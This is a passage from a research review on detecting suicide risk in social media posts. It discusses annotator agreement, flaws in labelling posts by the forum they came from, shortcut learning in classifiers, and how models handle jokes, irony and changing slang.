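| Total | 706 | 44 | 750 |

The coders gave the same answer for 677 + 23 = 700 tweets:

observed agreement = 700 / 750 = 0.933

Labelling at random with the same totals, both would say "actual suicide" for 698/750 × 706/750 of the tweets and "off-topic" for 52/750 × 44/750:

chance agreement = 0.876 + 0.004 = 0.880

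kappa = (0.933 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) = 0.44

Nearly all the tweets were about actual suicide, and the coders easily agreed on those. At least one coder called 73 tweets off-topic, but both did so for only 23. For designing a system to recognise jokes, this low overlap is more relevant than the agreement on tweets about actual suicide.

Kappa was low partly because of how Metzler and colleagues chose the 750 tweets. They used tweets that their classifier had already put into a relevant category, which left few off-topic tweets for annotators to agree on. In a random sample of about 1,000 tweets, 34% were off-topic, so kappa might have been higher there. On the other hand, their data contained few of the most common jokes, because their search terms included "suicide", "suicidal" and third-person phrases such as "killed himself", but not "kill myself". Of the six example sentences, only the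 news report would have entered the dataset.

The classifier had the same difficulty as the coders. Of 40 tweets that a coder judged not serious or was unsure about, it correctly labelled 18 as irrelevant and labelled 13 as suicidal ideation. Those 13 included exaggerations, sarcasm, song lyrics or band names, and statements that the writer was not suicidal.

### Experts and crowds

*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) compared experts with crowd workers on 245 users of a Reddit suicide forum. Four specialists in suicide assessment and a group of crowd workers read each user's posts from that forum and judged the risk to be absent, low, moderate or severe. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators. The crowd workers' agreement was 0.55,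 measured across their larger set of 865 users.

The crowd gave 123 of the 245 users the same level as the experts' consensus, 84 a higher one and 38 a lower one. The most common error by far was rating moderate risk as severe, for 51 of 115 users. As a result, the crowd rated 96 users as severe, while the experts rated 44, and only 34 users were in both groups. A team using the crowd's ratings would therefore have had more than twice as many urgent cases and still missed ten that the experts rated severe. Shing and colleagues suggest that false alarms are the better error when a person will review each case. However, everyone in the sample had posted in a suicide forum, so the study doesn't show whether a crowd would be as cautious about a joke on an ordinary feed.

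Instructions may matter as much as training. Two of the experts received only brief definitions of the four levels. The other two, like the crowd, received a longer guide covering suicidal thoughts, feelings such as hopelessness, practical preparations and the person's circumstances. Agreement was 0.77 for the first pair and 0.84 for the second. Clearer guidance is a plausible explanation, but with only two people in each pair, the difference could simply reflect who they were.

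Experts in other studies have agreed less well. The two in Liu's study reached only 0.52, but they were labelling tweets on which the crowd workers had disagreed. In *Exploring the Risk of Suicide in Real Time on Spanish Twitter*, experts in suicide risk reached moderate agreement, and the researchers wondered whether those with a research background read tweets differently from those with a clinical one. Krishnan's three psychiatrists, by contrast, had weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 without first practising the labelling together. However, those figures come from only 20 posts, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

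In Liu's study, the crowd's majority label matched the experts' label on 84% of the tweets the experts agreed on. Crowd workers could reasonably label every text, with experts reading the ones the workers disagree on and a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the workers share.

### Replies and earlier posts

O'Dea's coders often felt they needed to see more than the tweet. If a friend's first reply to a joke about a worksheet is "same, I'm still on question two", the friend has taken it as a complaint about homework. If the reply is "are you ok? that's the third time this week", the friend has noticed a pattern that an annotator can't see from the joke alone.

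*The Role of Features and Context on Suicide Ideation Detection* (Wang, Wan and Paris, 2016) tested whether replies would help a classifier on O'Dea's data. The classifier reached a macro F1 of 58.6 out of 100 using only the words of the tweet. Combining the tweet and its replies into one text lowered the score to 57.1, presumably because the classifier could no longer distinguish the replies from the tweet. Keeping them separate raised it to 60.7, a gain small enough to be due to chance (p = .084). Adding features of style, such as pronouns and punctuation, raised it to 61.7, a significant improvement on the tweet alone.

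The gain is smaller than the worksheet example would suggest. Most tweets had only one reply, and the classifier relied on counts of single words. The test was also flawed, because Wang and colleagues scored the classifier on how well it reproduced the judgements of O'Dea's coders, who had judged each tweet without its replies. If a reply showed that the coders had misread a tweet, a classifier that used the reply to correct the mistake would be marked wrong. Annotators also need to read the replies if the test is to measure how much replies help.

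Replies also arrive late, and some people in trouble get none, whereas earlier posts are available at once. For *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, Li and Zhao (2025) collected 500 sequences of three posts from a suicide forum, with other users' comments on the first two. Two annotators graded the latest post alone, then again with the earlier posts and comments in view. The second time, they raised the grade in 171 cases and never lowered it.

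Li and Zhao conclude that readers of single posts underestimate risk, but their labelling rules make that result likely. Any mention of past self-harm puts a user in the second-highest level, and any mention of a past attempt puts them in the highest, however long ago it happened. Reading more text can only add such mentions. Shing and colleagues had a similar rule, under which a later post about feeling better never lowered the level. Past attempts do increase risk, so there is a case for counting them. But a label that combines past and present risk will give "I tried to end my life ten years ago, and I'm so glad I'm still here" the same risk level as an attempt made last night.

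Li and Zhao had language models predict the grade of the latest post from the two earlier ones. Adding the comments raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, but lowered it by 0.06 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

### Agreement among readers and the risk to the author

If Aisha, Ben and Cara post the same worksheet joke, sensible annotators will give all three posts the same label. They will agree perfectly, but the label won't show that Cara needs help. Checking whether annotators are right about a person requires finding out how that person is doing.

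Few of these studies tried to check whether their labels measure real risk. O'Dea and colleagues did not compare theirs with questionnaires, clinical interviews or the accounts of friends and family, and they warn that even "strongly concerning" tweets may not have been sincere. Burnap and colleagues checked indirectly, by comparing the daily number of tweets their classifier labelled as possible intent with the number of suicides in England and Wales. The correlation was only 0.06. They found a very weak link for women's deaths on the same day (0.11, p = .03) and none for people under 35. These results do not support the idea that the labels measure risk, but they do not prove the labels wrong either. A single day may be too short a period for a link to appear, as Burnap and colleagues point out, and most people who tweet about suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

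Labels can also come from the people who wrote the posts. *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues, 2016) compared 135 people's tweets with their answers to established questionnaires about suicide risk. It reports that its program was accurate in 92% of cases, although 135 people is a small sample for training and testing a program. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues) took a similar approach with 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users for whom the researchers had clinically validated information.

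With labels like these, a program could learn from a suicidal person's joke that a reader would have marked as harmless. But people can hide suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, those who agree to share their posts may be unusual, and a label for a whole person doesn't show which post, if any, was a warning. A careful reader's judgement of a post is still useful to a moderator who has to decide whether it needs a reply tonight, as long as nobody treats that judgement as a measure of the author's risk.

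### Labelling tone, speaker and severity separately

Many of the disagreements above come from labels that combine several judgements. "Flippant" describes a tone, but systems use it to mean that the writer is safe. Metzler's category for suicidal ideation covers both first-person and third-person accounts, and Liu's "suicidal thoughts" includes a friend's thoughts as well as the writer's. An annotator who is sure about one part of such a label but unsure about another cannot record that difference.

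Designers could avoid this by asking annotators three questions. Is the tone joking, not joking or unclear? Whose thoughts or actions do the words describe? And how severe are the thoughts or behaviour that the words express, using C-SSRS levels where they fit? For each question, annotators should be able to answer that they can't tell. The six examples would come out like this:

| Example | Tone | Speaker or subject | Severity |
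|---|---|---|---|
| Homework joke | Joking | The writer | Cannot tell |
| Song lyric | Not joking | The voice in the song | Wish to be dead (level 1) in the lyric; nothing stated about the writer |
| News report | Not joking | Another real person | Death by suicide; nothing stated about the writer |
| Character in a story | Not joking | A fictional character | Possible wish to be dead (level 1) in the story; nothing stated about the writer |
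| Past crisis | Not joking | The writer | Attempt ten years ago; current ideation not stated |
| Present disclosure | Not joking | The writer | Thoughts of killing oneself (at least level 2) |

The homework joke gets "cannot tell" because the words are too exaggerated to take literally but don't rule out suicidal thoughts. "I haven't wanted to be here for weeks lol" has the same tone and speaker, but an annotator can record a probable wish to be dead. A scheme with a single "flippant" class would probably group the two together.

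Operators can then combine the answers to suit their purpose without labelling the data again. A school might alert a counsellor whenever a pupil expresses their own current suicidal thoughts, whatever the tone, and take no action on the lighthouse keeper passage. A platform worried about its readers might care more about the news report.

Three questions take longer to answer than one, and annotators will probably agree least about tone. Calculating kappa separately for each question would at least show which ones annotators disagree on most. If two of four annotators think Cara is joking and two do not, but all four think she is talking about herself, the designers can record both results.

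## What models learn from suicide forums

Labelling posts by hand is slow, so many researchers label them by the forum they came from. For example, they can count every post on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts, as suicidal and every post on some unrelated forum as harmless. This produces a far larger dataset than they could label by hand. But a model trained on it learns to tell one forum from another, which may not help it tell a person in danger from a person making a joke.

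### How a forum becomes a training set

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Choose a forum for the suicidal class, usually r/SuicideWatch.
2. Choose one or more other forums for the harmless class.
3. Download posts from both and remove duplicates and empty posts.
4. Give each post the label of its forum.
5. Train a model on most of the posts and test it on the rest.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) uses 231,998 posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers. The language model BERT reached an F1 of 97.4% on the test posts. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* uses 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and from forums such as r/socialanxiety, r/TrueOffMyChest, r/bipolar and r/geopolitics. Its best model reached 93.1%. The lower score makes sense because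 a post on r/TrueOffMyChest can be as personal and unhappy as one on r/SuicideWatch, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Some of the labels are wrong. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes its 500 hand-labelled posts as all coming from r/SuicideWatch, but 129 of them (26%) contained no explicit suicidal expression. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025) appears to reuse the same posts but traces them to 14 forums, so the share for r/SuicideWatch alone may differ.

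The harmless label is also unreliable because moderation creates part of the separation between forums. According to *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025), moderators of r/depression, r/anxiety and r/offmychest filter out explicit suicidal disclosures, while the guidelines of r/SuicideWatch invite them. Of the users who went on to post on r/SuicideWatch, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal beforehand, and the other 13% had expressed only vague distress. Someone may be in the same state of mind on both forums but write openly on only one, and the model will receive opposite labels for the two posts.

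### How a model can score well without recognising risk

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to identify. If the harmless posts come from forums about politics and cycling, a model can classify posts well based on whether they mention elections or bicycles, whether they contain a link and whether the writers talk about themselves.

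The shortcuts a model can learn depend on which forums researchers choose. *A Benchmark Suite* includes a second dataset that compares mental health forums with forums such as r/politics, r/sports and r/bicycletouring. The mental health posts are about 50% longer (1,285 characters against 852), contain twice as many pronouns for their length and rarely include links (3% against 26%). Models reached an F1 of 99.5% on this dataset. In the suicide dataset, where several of the comparison forums are also personal, both classes contain equally many pronouns for their length, and the suicidal posts are shorter (851 characters against 1,053). Depending on the dataset, a model could therefore learn to treat either longer or shorter posts as a sign of trouble.

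The effect on single texts is easiest to see in a deliberately simple model. Suppose it has trained on r/SuicideWatch and some forums about travel and politics. It adds up points and flags any text that scores 3 or more:

- a first-person word, such as "I" or "my": +1
- a phrase about dying that is common on r/SuicideWatch: +2
- a word of despair, such as "never" or "can't": +1
- each word typical of the travel and politics forums: −1

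| Text | Points | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One more worksheet from Mr Hale and I'm going to kill myself lol." | 1 + 2 | 3 | Flagged |
| "'Let me fall asleep and never wake', can't get this chorus out of my head." | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | Flagged |
| "I have decided not to live past the spring, so someone else should take over the travel budget." | 1 − 2 | −1 | Missed |

Only the third writer has disclosed an intention to die. The model misses it because the writer is calm, uses an unusual phrase and mentions travel and a budget. A neural network is far more sophisticated, but it is still trained only to predict which forum a post came from. It would learn to discount the chorus only if the harmless examples included enough posts about songs.

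A model trained with r/teenagers as the harmless forum would probably treat "worksheet" and "lol" as signs of safety and classify the homework joke as harmless. But it might also miss the risk in "I haven't wanted to be here for weeks lol".

*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) measured how much automatic labels favour classifiers that match words, using posts about stress instead of suicide. It tested simple classifiers on 12,906 posts from four datasets. Two datasets were labelled by human readers, and two were labelled automatically from keywords, communities or the writer's stated diagnosis. One classifier used short sequences of letters, which capture vocabulary, and another used 154 features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and types of word. Adding vocabulary to style lowered macro F1 by 0.07 on the human labels but raised it by 0.02 on the automatic ones. Among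 800 audited posts, the style classifier corrected 253 of the vocabulary classifier's errors. In 195 of these, the vocabulary classifier had flagged a harmless post that mentioned stress, such as an advert or educational post, and in the other 58 it had missed distress expressed without the usual words. These figures leave out any posts that only the style classifier got wrong.

Classifiers can also use style as a shortcut. When Hassan replaced the words of Reddit posts with their parts of speech, the style classifier's macro F1 hardly changed (0.734 against 0.739). Hassan takes this as evidence that the classifier does not depend mainly on vocabulary. But scrambling the parts of speech also made little difference (0.742), so the classifier may have been relying on a crude feature such as length or punctuation.

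*UNMASK* (2026) points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the features that happen to match the label. Finding a shortcut in the data therefore does not prove that a model uses it. To find out which features a model uses, researchers have to change a feature and see whether the model's prediction changes.

### SHINES and the missing jokes

In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SHINES to teach models the difference between joking about self-harm and meaning it. The dataset covers self-harm in general, with or without suicidal intent. They collected 4,206 posts from Reddit forums, ranging from r/SuicideWatch to ones about sports, politics and parenting, and added 1,000 posts written with ChatGPT, half of them about self-harm.

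Three annotators voted on whether each post was about self-harm, so the forum did not settle the label. They also marked the phrases, or spans, that expressed a casual mention or serious intent:

| | Self-harm posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,499 | 2,707 |
| With a casual mention | 34 | 2,707 |
| With serious intent | 2,488 | 0 |

In SHINES, every harmless post contains a casual mention, compared with 34 of the self-harm posts (1.4%). Someone who knew only whether a post contained a casual mention could label 5,172 of the 5,206 posts (99.3%) correctly. The dataset includes hardly any people like Ben and Cara, who joke about suicide and also think about it.

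The ChatGPT posts have this rule built in. For the harmless half, Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for casual or joking posts by an author in a light mood who was not going to harm themselves. One example in the paper has "a Dash of Dark Humor" in its title and ends by assuring readers that it is all in fun. Most real jokes don't include such a statement, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts behind a joke could add the same reassurance.

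Emoji also separate the classes. The most common emoji in the self-harm posts appears 1,337 times there and 56 times in the harmless posts, while the most common emoji in the harmless posts appears 721 times there and 3 times in the self-harm posts. Emoji appear in 59% of SHINES posts, but in only 46 of the 2,999 other Reddit posts (1.5%) that Yang and colleagues studied.

Ghosh and colleagues tested three open language models on a fifth of the data, with no ChatGPT posts in the test. In some versions, they trained the models to mark the casual and serious phrases as well as to classify the post. In some, they also supplied a guide to 100 emoji, with ratings of how likely each was to appear in a casual or a serious post. These are the F1 scores for classifying posts:

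| Version | Llama 3 | Mental-Alpaca | MentaLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Instructions and a few examples | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to classify | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trained to classify, with emoji guide | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Trained to classify and mark phrases | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Trained on both tasks, with emoji guide | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

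Llama 3 scored 0.74 before it had trained on SHINES, so that score cannot come from quirks it learned from the dataset, but its improvement to 0.88 might. The emoji guide contributes 0.03 or 0.04 of the improvement, and the researchers built the guide partly from emoji in the posts they had collected. When they moved or replaced the emoji in 20% of the training posts that had any, F1 fell by 2.5%. They conclude that emoji help the models understand context, but F1 would also fall if the models had simply learned which emoji belong to which class. Testing a classifier that saw only the emoji would help to decide between these explanations. If it scored nearly as well as the full models, there would be little reason to think they understand jokes.

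The overall score would barely change if a model failed on every person who jokes about a real risk. A fifth of the dataset should contain roughly 500 self-harm posts, including about seven of the 34 mixed posts. Missing all seven would lower recall by 1.4 percentage points.

In one post, the writer describes a current struggle with self-harm and adds hopeful hashtags. Llama 3 classified the post correctly, but the other two models labelled it harmless, and their explanations cited a focus on recovery. This error suggests that a positive tone can outweigh what a post states, although a model's explanation does not prove what caused its decision. A system that treats hopeful language as a sign of safety could easily treat a joke the same way.

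### Looking inside a trained classifier

Test scores do not show which features a classifier has learned. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) examined the internal workings of ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, after training it on posts by Reddit users whom Shing and colleagues had graded for suicide risk.

ALBERT's final layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each word or part of a word in a post. Ghanadian and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from 4,096 possible features while keeping most of them at zero. If a feature is active mainly in posts about debt, for example, researchers can treat it as a sign of how the classifier represents debt.

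The researchers then averaged the features across posts on each of 13 topics and compared them with the average for Reddit posts unrelated to suicide. They used the cosine distance between the two averages, *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A distance of 0 means that the classifier activates the same features in the same proportions for both groups of posts. A distance of 1 means that the groups have no active features in common. The researchers repeated this with a second classifier, which had trained on 30% of the Reddit data plus ChatGPT posts about topics that the Reddit data neglects. Five of the 13 topics show the range of results:

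| Topic | Classifier trained on Reddit | Classifier trained on Reddit and ChatGPT posts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The classifier trained on Reddit represented posts about immigration and bullying almost like ordinary Reddit posts, so it might miss someone whose suicidal thoughts arise from problems that its training data rarely mentions. Training the second classifier on ChatGPT posts seems to have helped, but it may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, because all the topic posts in the test were synthetic and people had written the ordinary ones. Style can't explain everything, because the distances for hopelessness and unemployment fell slightly.

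Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance does not prove that a topic affects the classifier's decisions. Their topics did not include humour, so it is unknown whether ALBERT has a feature for joking or whether such a feature would lower the risk score of someone like Cara. Researchers could find out by comparing jokes and disclosures with the same wording, switching off the features that differ, and checking whether the scores change.

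### New platforms and confirmed patients

If a classifier depends on shortcuts, it should score lower on text that lacks them. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well such classifiers work.

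Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, compared easily collected labels for schizophrenia with clinical diagnoses. They trained their first classifier to tell 861 followers of a schizophrenia charity's Twitter account from similar users. They assumed that the followers had the illness, which closely resembles labelling people by the forum they post in. They trained a second classifier on users who said they had been diagnosed, a third on users whose statements clinicians judged genuine, and a fourth on confirmed patients. Then they tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

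The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Who counted as having schizophrenia | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the charity | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who stated a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose statements clinicians found genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
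| Confirmed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best in cross-validation did far worse than guessing when tested on 20 real patients and 9 healthy people. It identified only 2 of the patients and wrongly flagged 5 of the healthy people. One of those five had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. Words such as "mental" and "illness" were common among the charity's followers, so the classifier treated the joke as evidence of schizophrenia. It also missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was typical of the comparison group.

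A test on 29 people gives only rough figures. The comparison also favours the fourth classifier, because 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook, while the other three classifiers were trained on Twitter. The fall in performance therefore reflects both a change of platform and a change from assumed to diagnosed illness. Both changes would also occur if a hospital applied a suicide classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch to patients' messages.

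Newer tests on suicide are less demanding. Song and colleagues tested their BERT model, trained on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, on 1,605 posts that a language model had written to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. Recall fell from 96.7% to 88.5%. But the new test contained no harmless posts, so a program that flagged every post would have scored 100%.

The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* includes one model with an F1 of 0.93 on 2,400 labelled tweets and another that used pictures posted by 841 people to predict which of them were at high risk. The second model reached an AUC of 0.72, and only 30% of the people it flagged were at high risk. The review warns that studies differ too much in their outcomes and methods for a direct comparison. Still, a model's score on labelled posts is not a safe guide to how well it will identify people at risk.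 Krishnan and colleagues state that their results, all from Reddit, have not yet been tested on chatbot conversations or clinical text.

### General language models

The web text used in the initial training of general-purpose language models probably includes posts from suicide forums, but developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check. Any r/SuicideWatch posts in that text are not individually labelled, and they appear alongside novels, lyrics and comedy. A model trained this way may therefore rely less on the difference between two forums, though it can still learn to associate certain words with danger. Its training text may also include some of the posts that researchers later use to test it, which would inflate its score.

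The wording of the prompt clearly affected the results when Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 three different prompts for judging posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. When they asked for a balanced expert judgement, recall was 85%. When they told the model to treat even subtle signs as suicidal, recall rose to almost 100%, but F1 was only 71%, which implies a precision of about 55%. Flagging every post in a test with equal numbers of suicidal and non-suicidal posts would give an F1 of 67%. A prompt that demanded strong evidence produced higher recall (90%) than the expert prompt, although such a demand would be expected to lower it.

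BERT reached an F1 of 97% after training on about 185,000 posts from the same two forums as the test posts, so it had learned what researchers would count as correct. Its score does not mean it is better than GPT-5 at identifying suicidal thoughts. If a quarter of r/SuicideWatch posts contain no explicit suicidal expression, a model that classified posts only by their wording could be marked wrong for reasonable answers.

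Hassan found a similar instability in a small version of Llama 3. The model identified 98% of the posts that annotators had marked as stressed in one Reddit dataset, with a precision of 61%, but only 20% of the positive posts in a Twitter dataset. Hassan concludes that the model relies on stress-related vocabulary. The labels may partly explain the gap, because the Twitter dataset counts a post as positive whenever its author has reported a diagnosis, so some of the missed posts may have shown no stress. On tweets that people had labelled for distress, the same model reached a macro F1 of 0.80, the best result in that comparison. Companies have since released much stronger models, but their scores on forum labels would have the same problem.

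### Better training texts and harder tests

Researchers can remove many shortcuts by adding hard negatives to the training data, which are harmless texts that resemble risky ones. Humour forums, discussions of lyrics and fiction-writing communities are good sources, because people there use words about death without necessarily disclosing suicidal thoughts. A model trained on enough of these texts can no longer classify by those words alone.

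The evidence for hard negatives is still indirect. *A Benchmark Suite* contains a dataset for detecting bipolar disorder, with harmless examples from forums such as r/depression as well as r/geopolitics. Models still reached an F1 of about 98%. But the researchers had searched for positive posts in which users said they had bipolar disorder, so the word "bipolar" may have been enough to identify them. Hard negatives need to contain the words that would otherwise distinguish the positive posts.

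Joking posts also need human labels. If researchers mark every post from a humour forum as harmless, as SHINES does, they will teach the model that anyone who jokes is safe. Some jokes contain a real disclosure, so joking posts have to appear in both classes.

Paired examples can provide them. A writer takes a text and changes only what should change the label:

| No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|
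| "One more worksheet and I'm going to kill myself lol." | "It isn't the worksheets, I keep thinking about killing myself lol." |
| "'Never wake' is the best line on the album." | "'Never wake' is the best line on the album, and it's what I want too." |

The two texts in each row share a topic and a tone, so neither topic nor tone can predict the label. Texts in the left column contain no disclosure, but their authors could still be at risk. Hassan says robust classifiers need deliberate measures and cites research on such pairs as one example, but neither Hassan nor Ghosh and colleagues tested the pairs on jokes about suicide. Their benefit here is plausible but unproven. If one person writes all the pairs, a model may also learn that writer's habits.

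Another remedy is to make a model base its decision on clinical symptoms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* describes depression classifiers constrained to varying degrees by the symptoms in PHQ-9, a standard screening questionnaire. Across three social media datasets, these classifiers generalized to new data substantially better than an ordinary BERT model. Designers of suicide classifiers could try the same with the C-SSRS levels, although a joke can mention a wish to be dead as clearly as a sincere disclosure can.

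Every model should be tested on some sources that were left out of its training data entirely. *A Benchmark Suite* did this for its general mental health dataset, and F1 fell from 99.5% to 96.0%. The test was still easy, because the model only had to separate new forums on borderline personality disorder and social anxiety from new forums on travel and geopolitics. The paper also removed users who had posted in both kinds of forum. This stops a model from scoring well by recognising individuals, but it excludes people who write about both depression and everyday subjects such as cycling.

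A harder test for a suicide classifier would use posts from a humour forum, a fiction community and a different platform, with human labels and a separate score for each source. Designers should also train a second classifier only on length, links, punctuation and emoji. If it scores 90% on the original dataset, another model's 97% is much weaker evidence that the model can recognise suicide risk.

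## Detecting irony, metaphor and hidden ideation

Better training texts do not remove the need to interpret what people write. Compare three invented posts:

- Hyperbole: "This queue is killing me."
- Irony: "Living my best life", above a picture of someone lying face down on a kitchen floor.
- Metaphor: a picture of a phone with 1% battery, labelled "me", and a charger in another room, labelled "reasons to stay".

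Read literally, the first post exaggerates the writer's trouble, while the other two conceal it. A program that treats every figure of speech as harmless will classify the post about the queue correctly but may misclassify the one about the phone. A program has to detect that the wording isn't literal and then infer what the writer means.

### Cues and how they mislead

Readers use several cues to decide whether someone means a statement literally:

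| Cue | Why it suggests a joke or exaggeration | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial trigger | Few people want to die because of a worksheet | The worksheet may be the latest of many troubles, or the easiest to mention |
| Exaggeration | "I have died nine times in this meeting" can't be literally true | Despair also produces sweeping statements, such as "nothing will ever get better" |
| Emoji and laughter | A laughing face or "lol" often marks a joke | People add them to make a disclosure less awkward |
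| Meme template | Readers know the picture from hundreds of earlier jokes | Someone with suicidal thoughts can use the same picture |
| Audience | A group of friends may habitually joke this way | Friends are also the people many would tell first |
| The author's other posts | A feed full of similar jokes suggests a style of humour | The jokes may all come from the same lasting distress |

The cues are more useful together, but a classifier can still learn to rely on one of them, as happened with the emoji in SHINES.

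### Replies in private messages

Friends' private messages contain many of these cues. In *I'm gonna KMS* ("kill myself"), Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024) studied Instagram messages donated by 151 Americans aged 13 to 21. They found 2,019 exchanges that used the language of suicide or self-harm. Of these, 70% were exaggeration, humour or general discussion, 23% were about the personal experiences of someone in the conversation, and 7% were about other people.

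Ali and colleagues found both joking and serious talk in the conversations of 98 participants, only joking or exaggeration in those of 40, and only serious talk in those of 13. The sample is unusual because every participant had at least two conversations that had made someone feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Some of the serious messages came from participants' friends. Even so, a person's history of joking is a poor reason to assume that their next message is a joke.

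Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the same exchanges. It could tell messages about suicide or self-harm from other messages with 99% accuracy. Sorting them into personal disclosures, talk about others and hyperbole was harder, with 89% accuracy on single messages and 91% when the model saw the surrounding exchange of 15 to 20 messages. The extra context changed recall as follows:

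| Type of message | Recall, single message | Recall, whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Personal disclosure | 73% | 79% |
| Talk about others | 78% | 95% |
| Hyperbole | 97% | 94% |

The context helped most in working out whom a message was about, but it also corrected some mistakes about tone. In one exchange, a friend's alarmed reply showed that an apparent exaggeration was serious. In another, laughter helped to show that a remark about a cut was playful. But a reply only shows how the friend understood the message, and the friend may have misunderstood it.

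Even with the whole exchange, DistilBERT missed about a fifth of the personal disclosures. Of the 83 errors Qadir and colleagues list, 39 were personal disclosures labelled as hyperbole and 15 were the reverse. The first kind of error is worse for a system meant to find people in danger. One likely reason it was more common is that the model saw far more hyperbole in training. The article's table lists 1,262 exchanges of hyperbole and 498 disclosures. Its text swaps these counts, but the table fits Ali and colleagues' account better.

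The scores may also be too high. Qadir and colleagues roughly doubled the dataset by adding reworded copies of the exchanges, and it is unclear from the article whether they set the test data aside before or after doing so. If they set it aside afterwards, some test exchanges could be near-duplicates of ones the model had trained on.

### Earlier posts

In *Towards Emotion- and Time-Aware Classification of Tweets to Assist Human Moderation*, Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a user's earlier posts help to interpret tweets that a program could easily mistake for suicidal intent. They used 34,306 tweets from late 2018, each containing one of 248 phrases such as "wanting to die". Two psychology students, supervised by a clinical psychologist, had labelled the tweets and found suicidal intent in 12% of them, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.72. The researchers then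 collected 2.3 million other tweets by the same users and gave the model only those posted before the tweet it had to classify.

Their system uses one version of BERT to represent the tweet in question and another, trained to recognise emotions, to represent the earlier tweets. A separate network combines the earlier tweets in order, reducing the influence of old ones according to the time between posts and learning to give more weight to the few that seem relevant.

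The system reached a macro F1 of 0.804, compared with 0.767 for a BERT-based model that used the history but ignored the time between tweets. The best method without any history reached 0.588, but it used older language technology, so we can't credit the whole difference to the history. Varying the length of the history was a better test. Performance rose with up to two weeks of tweets, and more history brought no significant improvement. Users' tweets were sadder from about two weeks before a tweet showing intent, and less joyful in the final week.

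Sawhney and colleagues describe a user who tweeted vaguely about no longer wanting to be here and had earlier written about almost attempting suicide. A model linked another user's tweet about bereavement to suicidal intent because of the word "loss", although that user's recent tweets had become happier. A third user, whom the annotators had labelled as showing intent, had no recognisable pattern in their earlier tweets. About one user in eight had no earlier tweets.

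The labels limit what a model can learn about jokes from a user's earlier posts. Annotators could mark intent as present only if the tweet had a "somber and non-flippant tone", so Cara's joke about the worksheet would count as harmless no matter what she had posted the week before. A model trained on those labels would learn to disregard her earlier posts whenever her latest one was funny.

### Changing slang

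A system can also miss a message because it doesn't recognise the words. In *Social media and suicide*, mental health professionals and other specialists were asked to validate 98 terms for suicide in American English, but the terms date from 2018 and 2019. Ali and colleagues searched messages from 2020 to mid-2022 and found "kms" in common use but no results for "unalive". "Unalive" has since become a familiar euphemism, which some people use flippantly and others use seriously. Adding it to a keyword list will catch disclosures that the list would otherwise miss, but it will also flag jokes.

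Familiar words also cause false alarms. Athletes in one of the exchanges complain about "suicides", meaning running drills. Ali and colleagues' search for "die" also picked up "buddies".

A trained classifier has similar gaps. Qadir and colleagues say that DistilBERT handled "kms" well because it was frequent in their data, but may miss rarer or newer terms. All their participants were English speakers in the United States, so a school in Glasgow or Manila would need to account for other terms too. If teenagers switch to a new expression, the number of flags may fall without any change in how they feel. To check for this, someone who knows the current slang can regularly read a random sample of unflagged messages.

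### Suicide memes and FigSIM

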